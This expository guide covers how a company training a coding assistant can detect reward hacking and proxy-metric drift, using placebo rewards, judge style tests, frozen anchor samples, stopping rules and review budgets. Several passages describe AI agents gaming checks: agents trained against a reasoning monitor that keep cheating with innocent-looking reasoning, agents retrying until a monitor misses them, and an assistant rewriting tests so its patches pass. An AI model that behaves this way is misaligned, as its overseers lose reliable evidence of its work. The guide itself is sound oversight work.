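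*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas's high-stakes exam with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test without consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state exam, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color. The gap between white students and Black and Hispanic students also narrowed on the state exam, but hardly at all on NAEP.

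Texas students' fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in four years, well above the national gain, but the state exam showed even larger gains. An audit can therefore show that a gain is real but exaggerated. Students may not try hard on NAEP, but low effort biases the measured gain only if effort changes over time.

A coding company could copy this design by having people who don't work on the training write new tasks in an unfamiliar format. It shouldn't assume that a model judge can serve as the audit, because *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

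### Placebo rewards and equal lengths

A placebo reward shows how much a metric rises when training contains nothing useful. The researchers who improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores with random rewards recommended such a comparison, but a random reward is only one kind of placebo. It reveals gains that come from training as such, like a stronger habit of writing code. To find out what length contributes, the company has to reward length. Its results might look like this:

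| Gain during training, in points | Real reward | Random reward | Reward for longer explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge's approval | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Reviewers' acceptance | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the 12-point gain disappears when the reward is random, which makes the judge look fairly trustworthy. But the length reward shows that the assistant could have earned almost the same gain by writing more. It doesn't prove that the assistant did so. Each placebo requires another training run, though a shorter run on a smaller model may be enough to expose a bad metric.

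Comparing explanations of similar length takes less work. Suppose the judge's approval rate rose during training from 50% to 52% for patches with short explanations and from 70% to 72% for those with long ones, while the share of long explanations grew from 30% to 70%. Overall approval then rises from 56% to 66%, but only 2 of those 10 points remain when the company compares explanations of similar length. The other 8 come from the shift towards longer explanations, and part of that gain may be a real benefit.

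### Changing the style but not the content

The company can also test the judge directly by altering patches whose quality it already knows. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both rewrites that reverse an answer's meaning, which should change the judge's verdict, and rewrites that only paraphrase, reformat, expand or shorten the answer, which should not. The company needs both kinds because a judge that approves everything would pass every test of the second kind.

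Other tools damage answers in more specific ways. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that makes an answer longer and strictly worse by repeating sentences at the end, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. *RubricRobustness* describes flipping statements to their opposites, removing parts of an answer and adding irrelevant text.

For code, a style change might rename variables and rewrite comments, while a content change might remove the line that handles empty input. Suppose the judge approves 70 of 100 original patches, 78 after the style change and 66 after the content change. The style change then raises approval by 8 points, while the bug lowers it by only 4. If approval later rises by 8 points in training, style alone could account for it.

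Even small effects of style can change which candidates a judge selects. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), changing the style of 600 research ideas replaced 4.6% of the judge's top five and 15.9% of its top thirty. The best ideas mostly kept their places, but style had more effect further down the list, presumably because the differences between ideas were smaller there.

A style test can miss a problem because ordinary rewrites may preserve whatever the reward model overvalues (*DARC*, 2026). If every rewrite has to stay within 10% of the original length, for example, the test can't detect a preference for length. *DARC* therefore adds rewrites that remove wordiness, flattery and rigid formatting. The company should base its rewrites on its own list of ways the score could rise, and rerun the tests on every restyled patch in case the rewrite introduced a bug.

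### The proxy and the anchor on a frozen sample

The company can run all of these tests before training. During training, it needs to check whether the relationship between the proxy and expert judgment has changed. Jarmak recommends freezing a sample of tasks, recording both the proxy's verdict and an expert's on each result, and repeating this for later versions of the assistant. Each version must write new patches for the frozen tasks, because if the company only rescored the old patches with the same judge, the relationship would hardly change, whatever the assistant had learned.

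With 200 tasks, the results might be:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests and the judge | 100 | 150 |
| Of these, patches that reviewers accept | 80 (80%) | 90 (60%) |
| Failing patches that reviewers would accept | 10 | 5 |
| Acceptable patches in all | 90 | 95 |

The proxy rose from 50% to 75%, but the number of acceptable patches hardly changed. Before training, 20 of 110 unacceptable patches passed the proxy, and afterwards 60 of 105 did. The correlation between the proxy and the reviewers fell from 0.70 to 0.43, which is still clearly positive, so a company that checked only whether the two correlate would not notice the problem.

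The acceptance rate among passing patches fell by 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31. Jarmak advises choosing the statistic, the sampling plan and the method for calculating uncertainty before looking at the new version. Otherwise an analyst can keep changing them until the relationship looks stable.

A weaker relationship may mean that the assistant has found a loophole, the reviewers have become stricter, or the records are incomplete. Mixing some old patches into each new batch would reveal a change in the reviewers. Jarmak argues that the company should stop using the proxy to decide which patches to accept until it finds the cause. Raising the passing score would only make the assistant optimize harder against a proxy the company no longer trusts.

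A frozen sample also becomes outdated. If users start asking for different kinds of work, the old relationship may hold on the old tasks but fail on the new ones. The company then has to end the old series and start a new one, without joining the two into one curve.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold, or the company will be tempted to explain away each bad result. Suppose reviewers judge 300 passing patches from the original assistant, accept 70%, and then judge 300 from each later version. The company could stop if acceptance falls by 7.5 points or more. This rule would trigger about 2% of the time even if the true acceptance rate hadn't changed. It would catch a true fall of 10 points about 75% of the time and a fall of 5 points about 25% of the time.

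*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used only simulated training runs to test a rule based on the trend in the evaluation score instead. The rule stops a run after two consecutive falls in the score and keeps the best saved version. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the score peaked partway through and then declined, as in the gold-reward experiments. In the rest it kept improving. The rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on when the training loss levels off stopped 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

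Noise weakened the rule. Typical declines in the simulation were 0.10 to 0.30. When the random errors in each evaluation score increased from 0.05 to 0.12, the share of declining runs that the rule caught fell from 88.9% to 69.6%, and the share of healthy runs that it stopped rose from 7.2% to 14.0%.

Two features of the simulation probably make the rule look better than it would in practice. The evaluation score was true quality plus random noise, so the rule had an independent check from the start. A real benchmark that shared the reward's errors might keep rising, and the rule would then never stop a run. The healthy runs also improved until the end, whereas real runs often level off. If quality is flat and a developer evaluates it six times with random noise, the chance of two falls in a row is 52%. Stopping such a run loses little, because it was no longer improving, but the alarm would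 be poor evidence of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records.

### How a check wears out

A check used in training becomes part of the proxy being optimized. For example, Beam's developers had a model judge examine patches that passed the tests, and gave zero reward to any that it classified as a hack. This is a sensible way to discourage known hacks, but the judge's verdicts are no longer independent evidence that hacking has declined, because the model may have learned to hack in ways the judge misses. The team also used judges outside the reward calculation to look for suspicious successes.

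Jarmak recounts a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor model that read coding agents' written reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only their actions. But when the researchers trained the agents hard against the monitor, the agents kept cheating while their reasoning looked innocent. Light training had at first improved both ability and behavior, but the experiment did not establish how much training was safe. Jarmak therefore recommends keeping such a monitor's verdict out of the reward altogether.

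Using a check to choose between versions of a system can make its scores misleading, even if no version was trained on it. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of its assistant on 500 cases each, and 70% of each version's patches are acceptable. The highest score will be about 73.8% on average, purely by luck. A larger test would reduce the effect of luck, but not the check's systematic errors. If the check overrates long explanations, choosing the highest score will still favor versions that write them.

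Retrying has the same effect. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of attempts that cheat, and the system lets an agent try up to five times until an attempt isn't flagged. If the monitor's mistakes on different attempts are independent, an agent that always cheats gets past the monitor 67% of the time instead of 20%.

A company can slow this wear by using one set of tasks for everyday choices and another only before a release. It should record every look at the second set and replace the tasks once they have influenced a choice. Labels from an anchor wear out too. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used known outcomes to improve a judge's instructions, then tested the judge on separate tasks. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference came from only three cases,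 and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not change significantly. But the separate test tasks at least rule out the possibility that the judge was just repeating what it had learned from the labels.

### What a reliable anchor costs

Small declines take a lot of reviewing to detect. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the old assistant's patches and 65% of the new one's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patches needed from each version is

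(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

With two versions, that makes 2,740 reviews. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than 900 hours.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of reviews needed, because the company can ignore tasks on which the versions do equally well. If 12.5% of the tasks change from success to failure under the new version and 7.5% change from failure to success, about 620 tasks are enough, or 1,240 reviews at two per task. This estimate assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks come from each software project and their outcomes correlate at 0.1 within a project, the company needs 1.9 times as many tasks.

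Reviewer errors further increase the number of patches needed. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of good patches, the rate METR found for human patches, and 10% of bad ones. If the share of good patches falls from 70% to 65%, acceptance falls only from 50.6% to 47.7%. The company then needs about 4,660 patches per version, instead of 1,370, to detect the drop. Training the reviewers better or having two people judge each patch may well be cheaper than reviewing the extra patches.

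Noise can also distort the size of a gap. METR's 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Over that range, the 24-point gap between tests and maintainers would vary from about 16 to 29 points, so its existence is much more certain than its size. Where the reviewers might share a bias with the judge, a second anchor with unrelated errors can help separate the two, as in the method Afrin and Shihab proposed for judge panels.

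Few companies can afford thousands of expert reviews for every version. A realistic plan is to review a few hundred patches regularly, accept that this will reveal only large declines, and save the bigger comparison for a release. The company should not claim that quality "did not fall" when its regular reviews could not have detected a 5-point fall.

### One dissenting check against many that agree

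Suppose test passes, the judge's approval, the benchmark score and user acceptance have all risen, but the reviewers' acceptance rate has fallen. Whether the company should believe the reviewers depends on how much independent evidence the four rising metrics provide and how often the reviewers raise false alarms.

As before, let each rising metric multiply the odds of a real improvement by 4, starting from even odds. Suppose the reviewers' acceptance rate falls in 60% of cases where the target has not improved. The probability that the assistant really is better is then:

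| Independent evidence in the four rising metrics | If reviewers raise a false alarm 5% of the time | If they do so 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent metrics | 96% | 99% |
| The equivalent of two | 57% | 84% |
| The equivalent of one | 25% | 57% |

The company should probably trust the four metrics over the reviewers if the metrics are independent. But if the four provide only as much evidence as one metric, a reliable check that disagrees outweighs all of them.

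The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Quinn and colleagues argue that wrongly passing an agent is worse than wrongly failing it, because the first mistake releases a broken agent and the second requires a retry. If releasing a worse assistant does four times as much damage as holding back a better one, the company should release only when the probability of improvement exceeds 80%. In the table, two metrics' worth of agreement would then justify release if the check that disagrees is unreliable (84%), but not if it is reliable (57%). The ratio may be quite different when a retry means repeating weeks of training.

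Using such a table requires an estimate of the false-alarm rate. OpenAI has not disclosed one for its testers, and the study of the 9-protein score could not provide one. The coding company can estimate the rate by running its check on past versions that worked well in use.

Adding more checks also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent checks that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time will produce at least one 40% of the time. When only one check disagrees, reviewers should therefore usually examine a larger set of fresh patches before anyone abandons the run.

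Some findings should stop a run immediately, however many metrics have improved, such as the assistant rewriting the tests to make its patches pass. Jarmak recommends treating such violations as vetoes, because a weighted average lets many small gains outweigh one rare but serious failure. A veto needs a check with very few false alarms, so it works better for facts a program can verify, such as whether a test file changed, than for a reviewer's impression of the code.
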